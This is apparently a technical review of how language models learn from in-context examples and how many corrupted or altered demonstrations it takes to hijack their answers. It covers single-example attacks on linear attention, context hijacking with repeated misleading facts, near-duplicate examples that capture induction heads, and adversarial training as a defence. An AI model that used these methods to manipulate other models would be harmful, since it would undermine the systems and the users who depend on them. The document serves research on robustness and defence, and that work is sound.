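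In this account, the prior is the predictor's starting weights. Suppose these weights already give +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. A correct label then produces no error, so it has no effect on the first step, while each reversed label moves the prediction for our favourable query by −2η/N. In the Bayesian account, by contrast, every correct label is evidence against the reversed rule.

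The number of false labels needed to flip the answer then depends on the divisor N. If the layer divides by the number of examples in the prompt, more than half the labels must still be false when η = 1. But the layer's weights are fixed after training, so unless the network can count the examples, it will divide by a constant, such as the number of examples in its training prompts. If the constant is 16, nine reversed labels flip the answer after one step, whether the prompt also contains 7 correct labels or 151. In a deeper network, the correct labels would counteract the reversed ones at later steps, although a step size suited to 16 examples would overshoot badly on 160.

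The divisor also matters when every example is corrupted. If the layer divides by the number of examples in the prompt, three reversed labels have the same effect as a hundred. This does not fit the results of Bigelow and colleagues, who found that unwanted behaviour became more likely as unanimous demonstrations accumulated. With a constant divisor, each new example adds to the effect. Implicit gradient descent alone therefore does not predict whether the number or the share of corrupted examples matters, because that depends on how the network sets its step size.

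### One altered example in a trained model

The one-example proof by Anwar and colleagues concerns a trained model, not a hand-built one. The model is a single linear attention layer trained on regression problems without noise. Its prediction has the form given above, except that training inserts a matrix W into the comparison, which becomes xᵢ·Wx_query. They show that at any point in training, an attacker can replace any one of the M examples and obtain any chosen prediction exactly. If the replacement has an ordinary random input x_adv, the label it needs is:

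y_adv = ( M × target − Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·Wx_query) ) / (x_adv·Wx_query)

The sum covers the other M − 1 examples. With 16 identical inputs, a target of −1 and every comparison equal to 1, the formula gives −16 − 15 = −31, as before. The formula fails only if the denominator is exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random input. The attacker can also keep any nonzero label and choose the input instead. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the procedure, which has no way to detect and exclude outliers.

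The next tests used models with the full GPT-2 architecture, including softmax, again trained only on regression. Each prompt had 40 examples in 20 dimensions, and most of the models had eight layers. A search adjusted the chosen examples over 100 steps to bring the prediction close to the value an unrelated rule would give. Across 1,000 prompts and three separately trained models, changing a single input was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Attacks that changed only labels generally had to change several.

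The search can adjust 20 numbers in an input but only one in a label, which probably explains part of the difference. Limitations of the search may explain some of the rest. When Anwar and colleagues attacked ordinary least squares, altering one label was again much less successful than altering one input. Yet the least-squares prediction changes in proportion to each label, so a sufficiently extreme label, which the search did not reach, could almost always produce the target. The number of labels a search needs is therefore an upper limit on how many an attacker needs, and GPT-2-style models may be more fragile than the experiment suggests.

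Anwar and colleagues also trained eight-layer models on prompts of different lengths and attacked each model with prompts of the length it was trained on. Models with longer prompts were harder to hijack when the number of altered examples was fixed, but about equally robust when the share was fixed. This agrees with the formula, since one example in a prompt ten times as long needs a label about ten times as extreme, and a search with a limited number of steps may not reach it. But because each length had its own model, the result doesn't show whether adding honest examples to a prompt protects an already trained model.

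### Attacks that do not transfer

If two systems run the same algorithm, a prompt altered to make one give a particular answer should make the other give it too. Anwar and colleagues used this to test whether GPT-2-style models perform gradient descent. They altered prompts using the formulas for the one-layer model and gave them to the larger GPT-2-style models. The larger models' predictions became much less accurate but did not move to the attacker's target, whatever their depth.

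Ordinary least squares described the transformers' behavior little better. On attacked prompts, its predictions moved further from the transformers' as the target became more unusual. The gap was wider for attacks derived from a transformer than for those derived from least squares, so the transformers probably have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

These results are consistent with the close match that Akyürek and colleagues found, because that study compared predictions on ordinary prompts. Two procedures can agree on almost every prompt that occurs in training and still differ on one that an attacker has designed. Prompts designed by an attacker are the relevant test of manipulability, and on that evidence GPT-2-style models run neither one-step gradient descent nor least squares. Anwar and colleagues did not test the multi-step variants that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to deeper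 models. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that transfer tests examine only behaviour, so the differences could come from different implementations of the same basic algorithm.

Attacks also transferred poorly between some of the transformers. Models with three or six layers were vulnerable to each other's altered prompts, but larger ones often were not, even when they differed only in their random seed. If the same is true of language models, an attacker cannot rely on testing an attack on a separately trained copy, and no single formula can give the minimum number of corrupted examples needed for every model with the same architecture.

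### Training against attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks against itself. Anwar and colleagues used a shortened, five-step search to attack each prompt during training, and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Training against attacks that altered three examples made models much harder to hijack with attacks that altered seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training after ordinary training worked about as well as 500,000 steps of adversarial training from the beginning.

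Protection carried over best between similar attacks. Training against altered inputs helped considerably when the attacker could change both input and label, but only modestly when the attacker could change labels alone. It reduced accuracy on clean prompts very little, while training against altered labels reduced it moderately.

One-step gradient descent could become more robust only by learning less from every example, including uncorrupted ones. Accuracy fell only slightly after adversarial training, which suggests that the models learned a different procedure. If so, the vulnerability to a single example comes from the algorithm that ordinary training happens to produce, and other training can replace that algorithm.

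However, this defence is unusually easy in regression. Without noise, 20 examples in 20 dimensions normally determine the rule exactly. If an attacker alters seven of 40 examples, the other 33 still fit one rule exactly, so the altered ones stand out. Film reviews can't be checked this way, because an honest reviewer may have an odd opinion. Anwar and colleagues advise caution because their task is so simple.

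Later theory covers a second simple task, in which the model must identify which of several bell-shaped clusters a point comes from. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) connects adversarial training with the best possible robust classifier for that task and, like the earlier work, analyses a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Neither work tests a model trained on language.

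### True context that misleads

In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the account to prompts that contain nothing false. They repeated a sentence saying that a famous tennis player is not good at basketball, then had OpenAI's GPT-2 models complete a sentence about the player's best sport. GPT-2 small (12 layers) switched from tennis to basketball after 2 repetitions, GPT-2 medium (24 layers) after 8, and GPT-2 large (36 layers) after 11.

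Those three numbers come from a single example sentence. Li and colleagues also tested four sets of 300 to 700 facts, on models with up to 48 layers, and the average number of repetitions again rose with depth. Their averages leave out every prompt that failed to change the answer before the context was full. The averages therefore understate how many repetitions were needed, probably most for the models whose answers were hardest to change.

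Li and colleagues explain the trend by treating each layer as one step of gradient descent. In their simplified task, a boundary divides points into two classes. The prompt contains N copies of one misleading example, which lies at the boundary, close to the query but with the opposite label. The training tasks all resemble an average rule, so the model can memorise that rule and answer without demonstrations. Gradient descent starts from the memorised rule, and the misleading copies pull the predictor away from it.

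Li and colleagues prove that the best step size is roughly proportional to 1/(nL), where L is the number of layers and n is the number of examples in a training prompt. A deeper model therefore takes more steps, but smaller ones. In d dimensions, the fraction of the predictor's initial disagreement with the misleading label that remains after the last layer is about:

(1 − Nd/(nL))^L

Their upper limit on the error rate falls as this fraction rises. Misleading examples do more harm as N grows, and less if the model trained on longer prompts. The effect depends on the number of corrupted examples relative to the length of the training prompts, as with the constant divisor above.

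The formula leaves out constants and slowly varying factors. If we set them to one and take Nd/n = 0.9, one layer preserves 10% of the disagreement and four layers preserve 36%. No depth preserves more than 41%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few layers. By the same formula, halving the disagreement takes only about 2% more copies in a 36-layer model than in a 12-layer one, which is far too little to explain a rise from 2 repetitions to 11. The larger GPT-2 models also have wider layers and many more weights, and may encode the player's sport more strongly. Copying could also contribute, since each repetition adds another "basketball" to the prompt.

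Experiments on the simplified task give better evidence about depth itself. Li and colleagues trained linear transformers on 20-dimensional problems with 10 to 40 examples, and deeper models stayed accurate through more misleading examples. The same was true of models with the GPT-2 architecture that differed only in their number of layers. But the proof requires training prompts with at least on the order of d² examples, where d is the problem's dimension. That is 400 here, so these experiments support the trend outside the conditions of the theorem. As misleading examples accumulated, the linear models' accuracy fell towards 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, whereas a fully successful attack would have reduced it to 0%.

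Anwar and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from depth in models with up to 16 layers. The architecture cannot account for the disagreement, because both groups trained GPT-2-style networks with eight heads per layer and activations of 256 numbers. The attacks were very different:

| | Li and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted examples | Correct, and the same for every model | Altered freely to suit each model |
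| Rest of the prompt | Nothing but copies of the misleading example | Mostly honest examples |
| What the model can fall back on | A rule memorised in training | The honest examples |
| Measure of failure | Wrong class | Closeness to the attacker's target |

Smaller steps help against a fixed example because each layer moves the predictor less. An attacker who can see the weights may compensate by making the altered example more extreme. Both results can therefore be right. Depth may protect a model from misleading material not tailored to it but do little against an optimised attack. Testing this explanation would require running both attacks on the same trained models, which neither group did.

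GPT-2 dates from 2019. The resistance that Qiu and colleagues found in the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models is consistent with a benefit from scale, but again the models differ in many ways besides depth.

### Whether pretrained language models do this

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks trained only on regression or classification problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) extended the account to models trained on ordinary text. Without the softmax, an attention head's output for the query is the sum of two terms, and only the second depends on the demonstrations. That second term has the same form as a change to the weight matrix in the first. Dai and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning. On this view, a very long list of demonstrations would also be a kind of training set.

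"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compares in-context learning with fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six classification datasets. The fine-tuning updated only the matrices that produce attention's keys and values, taking one step per demonstration. Of the queries that fine-tuning corrected, demonstrations in the prompt also corrected 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. The cosine similarity between the changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one, against almost exactly 0 for random changes.

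The overlap in corrected answers is weaker evidence than it looks. On the film-review dataset SST-2, demonstrations raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 73.9%. A method that answers 92.7% of queries correctly will share most of its correct answers with almost any other method, and the overlap on this dataset was 91.8%. The large gap in accuracy is also a reason to doubt that the two processes are the same.

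*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the similarity scores that Dai and colleagues had reported. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.19 to 0.10. An untrained network, which cannot learn in context, scored as well as the trained one, at about 0.09 on the five datasets where Deutch and colleagues compared them. The trained model scored higher on a corrected measure of attention weights (0.22 against 0.15), so some of the similarity may be real.

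Deutch and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning changes a layer based on errors passed back from all the later layers, while in a single pass through the prompt, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. When they replaced ordinary fine-tuning with a version that respects this limit, the similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17. This suggests that a weaker form of the claim could be true, though 0.17 is still low.

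Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised a broader set of objections in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*. One is that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, whereas Meta's LLaMA has far fewer entries near zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so counting small entries in the separate matrices is a weak test. Shen and colleagues' objection to the scaling factor η/N is stronger, because fixed weights cannot adjust it to every prompt and it becomes infinite when there are no demonstrations.

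Shen and colleagues also object in principle that a gradient step averaged over all the demonstrations gives the same result in any order, whereas language models are sensitive to order. A defender can answer that the construction by Akyürek and colleagues processes examples one at a time, so order may matter. Shen and colleagues tested this reply with eight demonstrations in ten different orders. LLaMA-7B's in-context predictions varied more across orders than its predictions did after fine-tuning with methods that process one example at a time.

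They also compared LLaMA-7B's most likely next words after reading up to eight demonstrations with those after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. However, they fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, which is far from the few small steps the account proposes. They tried updating the whole model and a few plausible parts of it, but could not search every part for a hidden predictor. They accept that the claim they tested, which covers every model and every task, may be too strong.

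The narrower claim, that some small predictor inside a language model learns by gradient descent, has therefore not been ruled out. But we can't use it to predict the effect of corrupted examples until someone finds the predictor and measures its step size and starting weights.

Newer work has replaced the rough analogy with an exact identity. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that the effect of context on a transformer block is the same as a small change to the weights that follow the attention layer. The core of the argument takes one line. Let a be the attention output for the query with the demonstrations present, a₀ the output without them, and W the next weight matrix. Then:

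Wa = (W + ΔW) a₀, where ΔW = W(a − a₀) a₀ᵀ / |a₀|²

The change ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a corresponding result for a block modelled on Google's Gemma. The identity holds however the attention layer produces a and a₀, so the complaint that earlier derivations had to leave out softmax does not apply to it.

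For the same reason, we can infer little about learning from the identity. It would hold for an untrained network or a prompt of random words, and ΔW need not reduce error on the demonstrations. ΔW also depends on the query, so the demonstrations do not produce a single trained predictor that the model could apply to every input. *Learning without training* derives learning dynamics from such changes, but to predict a crossover point we would need to know how ΔW grows in a real language model as correct and corrupted examples accumulate. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity to more general blocks but leaves the study of models trained on language to future work.

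## What induction-head copying predicts

According to the copying account, a model's induction heads label a new review by copying the labels of the earlier reviews most similar to it. The harm from a corrupted example then depends on how much attention it receives, so one false label on a review very similar to the new one could outweigh many correct labels on less similar reviews.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

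Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a circuit made of two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit continues it as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it. The token "sat" now carries a record that "cat" came before it.
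2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "cat", with all these records. The record on "sat" matches, so "sat" receives most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "sat" into the current token's activation, which makes "sat" more likely to come next.

The circuit works equally well on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises the probability of predicting that token next.

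A single layer cannot carry out both steps, and one-layer models lack the sharp improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too. In small models built only from attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the evidence was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same stage of training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is broader than learning to label reviews.

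In its literal form, the circuit could not learn the film-review task. The prompt ends with an arrow, which matches all 16 earlier arrows equally well, so the head would copy an even mixture of eight "positive" and eight "negative" labels regardless of the reviews' content. Reversing labels in pairs leaves that mixture unchanged, so it would not affect the head's output.

### Matching meaning instead of tokens

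To label reviews, a head has to match an earlier example that is similar to the query but doesn't share its tokens. Olsson and colleagues found such a head in their 13-billion-parameter model. They tested it on lines that each paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, then gave a number for that combination of categories. When the model had to predict the next number, the head placed about 65% of its attention on the numbers from earlier lines with the same combination. The head also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head.

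Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish two kinds of induction head. Token-level heads copy exact text, while concept-level heads copy whole words by meaning and handle tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers removed the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A corrupted example could therefore attract attention through its meaning even if it shared no wording with the query.

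Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, applied the idea to sentence classification, using "foo" and "bar" as labels so that the words' meanings gave no clue to the answer. They concluded that certain heads compare the query with each demonstration and pass on the labels in proportion to the match. In Llama-7B and GPT-J, switching off the six heads that promoted the correct label lowered average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing because the heads for the other label were still working, and the models usually gave that label instead.

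*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a fuller description, based on three base models with 3 to 4 billion weights. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it, much as a previous-token head would. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads in later layers compare the query's class with these records and copy the labels that match. Gao and Gao describe the readers as induction heads that match by class.

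They also tested something close to a single corrupted example by replacing one sentence in a six-demonstration prompt with a sentence of the opposite class and keeping the original label. This raised L, the log-odds of the wrong label, by between 0.86 and 2.87 in different tests, which multiplies the odds by between 2.4 and about 18. In another set of prompts, L rose by only 0.23 for Llama-3.2-3B, so the effect varies widely. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class barely changed the answer.

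### A vote weighted by similarity

We can treat each head as holding a vote among the labels in the prompt. The head gives label *i* a score sᵢ, which reflects how well its example matches the query. Softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight of label *i* = e^sᵢ / Σ e^sⱼ

The head then raises L in proportion to the total weight on unwanted labels and lowers it in proportion to the total weight on normal ones.

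Suppose that N − 1 honest examples all carry the normal label and have the same score, while one corrupted example scores higher by an amount *a*. The honest labels have a combined weight proportional to N − 1, and the corrupted label has a weight proportional to e^*a*. The corrupted example outvotes all the others if:

*a* > ln(N − 1)

This threshold grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, so it rises only from about 2.7 for 16 reviews to 5.1 for 160. One corrupted example can be enough at either length, although its share of the prompt falls from 6% to 0.6%.

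An example's influence is bounded here, unlike in linear regression. However high its score, an example can receive at most all of a head's attention, so it can move L only as far as that head's output allows. This bound offers little protection because an attacker only needs to take over the vote.

The film-review prompt has fewer correct labels competing with the reversed one than the formula assumes, because only half of its reviews are favourable. If the heads attend only to favourable reviews, a reversed label on a near-duplicate of the query competes with seven correct labels in the short prompt and 79 in the long one, which lowers the thresholds to 1.9 and 4.4.

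If labels are instead reversed at random, the corrupted reviews are no closer to the query than the correctly labeled ones. The vote then ties when half the labels are reversed (8 of 16, or 80 of 160), and the answer flips just past that point. The copying account therefore predicts that the share of corrupted examples matters when they are ordinary reviews, but that a single one may be enough to flip the answer if it closely resembles the query.

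Whether a near-duplicate can gain an advantage of 2.7 or more depends on how sharply the heads match. They match exact repeats sharply enough. On repeated random text, one of the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues examined gave the expected token 75% of its attention, which among 160 tokens would take an advantage of 6.2 over the rest. Matches between broad categories are much weaker. If the four combinations of month, colour, animal and fruit were equally common, the 65% figure would correspond to an advantage of about 1.7. Gao and Gao report a difference of 0.2 to 0.4 between classes for a single reader, with a spread of about 0.5 between individual labels.

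A randomly chosen review is therefore very unlikely to dominate the vote, but a verbatim copy of the query might well do so, with a paraphrase somewhere in between. The attacker also has to know or guess the query, which is easy for a user but harder for the author of a web page. The near-duplicate would also have to draw attention from many heads at once, because Gao and Gao found that no head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 to the log-odds.

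Putting a corrupted example at the end of the list can help a little, because the reader heads favour later labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 between the first and the last. This gives the example part of the advantage it needs. But about two dozen other heads reduce the influence of the most recent label. When Gao and Gao switched those heads off, the models followed the last label much more closely.

### Label words and the limits of attention

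The vote described so far leaves out the model's prior. The labels "positive" and "negative" mean something before the model reads any demonstration, and that meaning works against reversed labels. Gao and Gao measured this effect with twelve demonstrations labelled with category names, such as "animal" and "food", and then with the same names exchanged. They compared the results to divide the log-odds into a part that follows the demonstrations, R, and a part that follows the words' meanings, P. Across the three models, R was 2.7 to 2.9 and P was 2.2 to 2.7. With the names exchanged, the two parts nearly cancelled, so even twelve unanimous false demonstrations left the models close to undecided.

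We can add this to the vote by treating P as fixed and assuming that the heads attend only to examples of the query's class:

L = R × (share of the vote for the unwanted label − share for the normal label) − P

With R = 2.8 and P = 2.5, random reversal flips the answer only when it reaches 16 of 16 labels or 152 of 160, rather than just over half. A near-duplicate needs an additional advantage of ln((R + P) / (R − P)), or about 2.9. In the simple case with N − 1 honest rivals, this raises the threshold to 5.6 for 16 reviews and 7.9 for 160. These numbers are sensitive to small changes in R or P because the two values are close. If P were slightly larger than R, copying alone could never flip the answer, however many labels the attacker reversed. In the Bayesian account, by contrast, enough evidence normally overcomes any prior above zero.

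That ceiling on R has some direct support. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to the attention that each reader pays to matching labels:

attention on matching labels = *n*e^*s* / (*n*e^*s* + K)

Here *n* is the number of matching labels, *s* is their score, and *K* stands for everything else in the prompt. With twelve demonstrations, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B. It also predicted the results for one demonstration per class fairly well. It failed with 18 demonstrations, where the typical error was 0.15 for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama, about twice the limit Gao and Gao had set, and the predictions were nearly always too high.

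Each head devotes a roughly fixed amount of attention to matching labels. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so extra examples mostly divide the same attention among themselves. This doesn't affect the comparison behind ln(N − 1), which concerns labels competing within one head, provided that the scores stay the same as the prompt grows. But adding more unanimous false examples should soon have little further effect. In the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, however, the log-odds kept growing as a power of the number of demonstrations, so something besides these heads must contribute, at least in those tasks.

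Very short prompts may not trigger copying at all. In Qwen3-4B, an early signal tracks whether any label has appeared twice. Until one has, the readers attend to the first token of the prompt and copy no particular label. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two and 96% with six. A single false example in an otherwise empty prompt should therefore have little effect through this circuit. This control would not block the same example among correctly labeled reviews, because their labels have already repeated. Llama-3.2-3B has a weaker version of the control. It gave a label in 67% of prompts without repeated labels, compared with 10% for Qwen.

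### False labels in GPT-J

The best-known evidence that copying heads spread false labels comes from *Overthinking the Truth* by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023). They tested eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones, focusing on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The tasks were 14 text classification datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech. They permuted the labels in each prompt and compared the models' accuracy on these prompts and on correctly labelled ones.

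With 40 demonstrations, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 percentage points on average. The reduction was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct and half permuted. On datasets with more than two classes, the model gave the answer required by the false rule twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it had at the start, so the permuted labels did more than confuse it.

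Halawi and colleagues then decoded the answer from the activations at each layer, as if the model had stopped there. Early in the network, true and false demonstrations led to similar accuracy. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy with false demonstrations fell, and skipping every layer after the 16th raised it from 37.4% to 47.7%. Skipping only the attention heads in those layers worked just as well, while skipping only the other components there made almost no difference.

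The result was weaker elsewhere. In the 20-billion-weight model GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads slightly reduced accuracy on permuted prompts. The pattern across layers also varied with prompt format. On the film-review dataset SST-2, accuracy rose and then fell for only ten of the 15 formats.

To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each head by how much more attention it paid to labels of the query's class than to other labels. They used a toy task for this, in which the model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. They then removed the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and tested GPT-J on the 14 real datasets:

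| Labels in the prompt | Accuracy lost with 40 demonstrations | Share of the loss that removing five heads recovers |
|---|---|---|
| All permuted | 28 points | 39% |
| Random | 15 points | 31% |
| Half correct, half permuted | 12 points | 15% |

If we multiply the average loss by the average recovery, the five heads account for about 11 points with permuted labels, 5 with random labels and only 2 with half-correct labels. The recovery percentages are also noisy because the loss was very small on some of the datasets they average over. With half-correct labels, removing the five heads increased the loss on several datasets, and removing five random heads increased it by 16.5% on average.

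The weak result for half-correct labels is roughly what a vote should produce. When true and false labels are equally common, a copying head passes on about equal amounts of each, so removing it changes little. Accuracy also changed smoothly as Halawi and colleagues raised the share of false labels from 20% to 80%, which fits a vote too. But this accuracy is again an average over many prompts, which can hide sudden flips. Halawi and colleagues also did not vary how closely a false example resembled the query, so their experiment did not test the prediction that separates copying from the other accounts.

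Even with all labels permuted, removing the five heads left more than 60% of the damage. Halawi and colleagues may have missed some of the components involved, and they note that setting a head's output to zero can itself disturb the model. On the toy task, removing more heads, up to 75, helped further. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that removing certain heads made two chat models less likely to continue harmful text.

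### Heads that apply a rule

A head that only copies cannot produce an answer that is absent from the prompt, but language models can. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found heads that help explain how. They gave six models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. All six learned to add the extra one, and became more accurate with more demonstrations, even though the answer to the final sum did not appear in the prompt.

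In Gemma-2 9B, the circuit has the same layout as an induction circuit. At each answer in the demonstrations, one group of heads attends to the equals sign just before it. Ye and colleagues think these heads record the difference between the answer the model predicted and the one given. At the final equals sign, a second group of heads attends to the earlier answers and retrieves this difference, which the model then applies to the new sum. With 16 demonstrations, the model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time. When Ye and colleagues replaced the output of six of these heads with their output on ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference. Llama-2-7B has heads of the same kind, and Ye and colleagues found that none of them were among the heads known to carry task vectors in that model.

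This means an attacker's false examples don't need to closely resemble the query, because every sum shows the same rule, whatever its numbers. If all examples influence the answer about equally, the outcome again depends on the share of examples that are false, and a single near-duplicate of the query has no special influence.

The film-review prompt could distinguish the two mechanisms if a hostile review in it were relabelled "positive". For a favourable query, a head that copies labels would then add weak support for "positive", whereas a head that retrieves the rule "reverse the label" would add support for "negative". The false label should therefore lower L in one case and raise it in the other. Ye and colleagues found the rule-retrieving mechanism in other tasks with a shifted or altered step, including multiple-choice questions and arithmetic in base eight, but reversed sentiment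 labels may work differently.

### How far models rely on induction heads

Disabling only a few heads can understate how much a model copies, because other heads do the same job. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) looked for groups of heads in GPT-2 small whose weights suit them to exchanging information. One group of 30 contained all five known induction heads. On repeated random text, disabling those five reduced the model's ability to copy by 60.8%, while disabling the whole group reduced it by 94.7%. Disabling random groups of the same size had almost no effect. The other 25 heads had little effect individually, so testing one head at a time would have missed them.

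Gao and Gao found the same problem in Qwen3-4B, where removing 20 readers together lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.74, but no single reader accounted for more than 0.09. The 39% recovery that Halawi and colleagues obtained from five heads may therefore underestimate the role of copying. For the same reason, disabling a handful of suspicious heads is unlikely to be a reliable defence.

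Models can copy without the usual signs of an induction head. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that were penalised in training for the standard attention pattern. Some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from neighbouring tokens. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a purpose-built copying component copied better than ordinary ones, though they had 4 induction heads rather than 13 to 15. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how readily a model copies.

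Reliance on copying also seems to change with size and training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing on an artificial sequence task, whereas a model with 3 billion still did better than chance. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B throughout its training, using tasks where copying gives the wrong answer. The direct contribution of heads favouring the copied answer peaked at 0.71 in log-odds after 9 billion tokens and had fallen below 0.10 by 336 billion. Both results suggest that today's far larger models may depend less on copying than GPT-J and GPT-2 do, but neither result comes from a model of that size.

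Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, question whether a strong induction pattern shows that a model depends on it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text interspersed with short repeated sequences that encourage copying. In the two smaller sizes, the repeated sequences made induction heads appear in earlier layers but did not make the models better at learning from demonstrations. They then removed the strongest induction heads and tested the models on tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. Performance fell most in the models trained on ordinary text, which Sabry and Belz take as evidence that the extra induction heads in the other models were largely redundant.

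Sabry and Belz's results support this less firmly than their title suggests. At 0.13 billion weights, removing induction heads cut the ordinary model's score by 22.6% and that of the model trained on repeated sequences by 4.9%. But removing random heads raised the ordinary model's score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. At 0.5 billion, the losses were 14.6% and 10.3%, and the order reverses once we subtract the effect of removing random heads. At 1 billion, the ordinary model had both the stronger induction pattern and the larger loss, as expected if the pattern did reveal dependence. The distinction Sabry and Belz draw between showing the pattern and depending on it is sound, but it needs to be tested on larger models, preferably by removing whole groups of heads and using prompts with false labels.

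## What task retrieval predicts

On the retrieval account, demonstrations mostly determine which of its existing tasks a model performs. A model that learned sentiment classification in training only has to identify the task from 16 labelled reviews, not learn it again. The reviews, the layout and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to identify it even if every label is wrong. Reversed labels might therefore do little harm, while a few examples that suggest a different familiar task could change the answer completely.

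### Moving a task from one prompt to another

The main evidence comes from transplants. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its demonstrations into a single activation:

1. They gave the model demonstrations such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →".
2. They recorded the activation at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. This is the task vector. It cannot contain the answer to the real query, which the model has not yet seen.
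3. They ran the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and overwrote the activation at the arrow with the task vector.

The second run includes no demonstrations, so the model can learn about the task only from the vector. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with demonstrations. With the query alone, they reached only 10% to 20%.

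Hendel and colleagues also gave a LLaMA-type model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the demonstrations showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the demonstrations showed past tenses and the vector came from prompts for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. If ordinary prompts work the same way, a corrupted example affects the output only by changing the vector. Its resemblance to the query, which is decisive for copying, should make no difference.

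Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to particular attention heads. They recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the model had no rule to infer, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. A head scores highly if this replacement alone makes the right answer much more probable. For GPT-J, they took the ten highest-scoring of its 448 heads and summed their average outputs into a function vector for each task. Adding the vector about a third of the way through the network had a large effect:

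| Model | Shuffled answers | With the vector | No demonstrations | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These averages over six tasks cover only queries that each model could answer after ten correct demonstrations. Even without the vector, demonstrations with shuffled answers raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 39.1%, as we should expect if demonstrations help partly by showing what kind of answer to give.

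The vector holds more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced it with vectors that favoured the same top 100 words, accuracy on antonyms fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so later layers apparently have to perform the task, which requires that the model already has the ability.

The experiments show that a vector is enough to make a model perform a task it already knows, but demonstrations may also work in other ways. An attacker who can only write text cannot insert such a vector directly.

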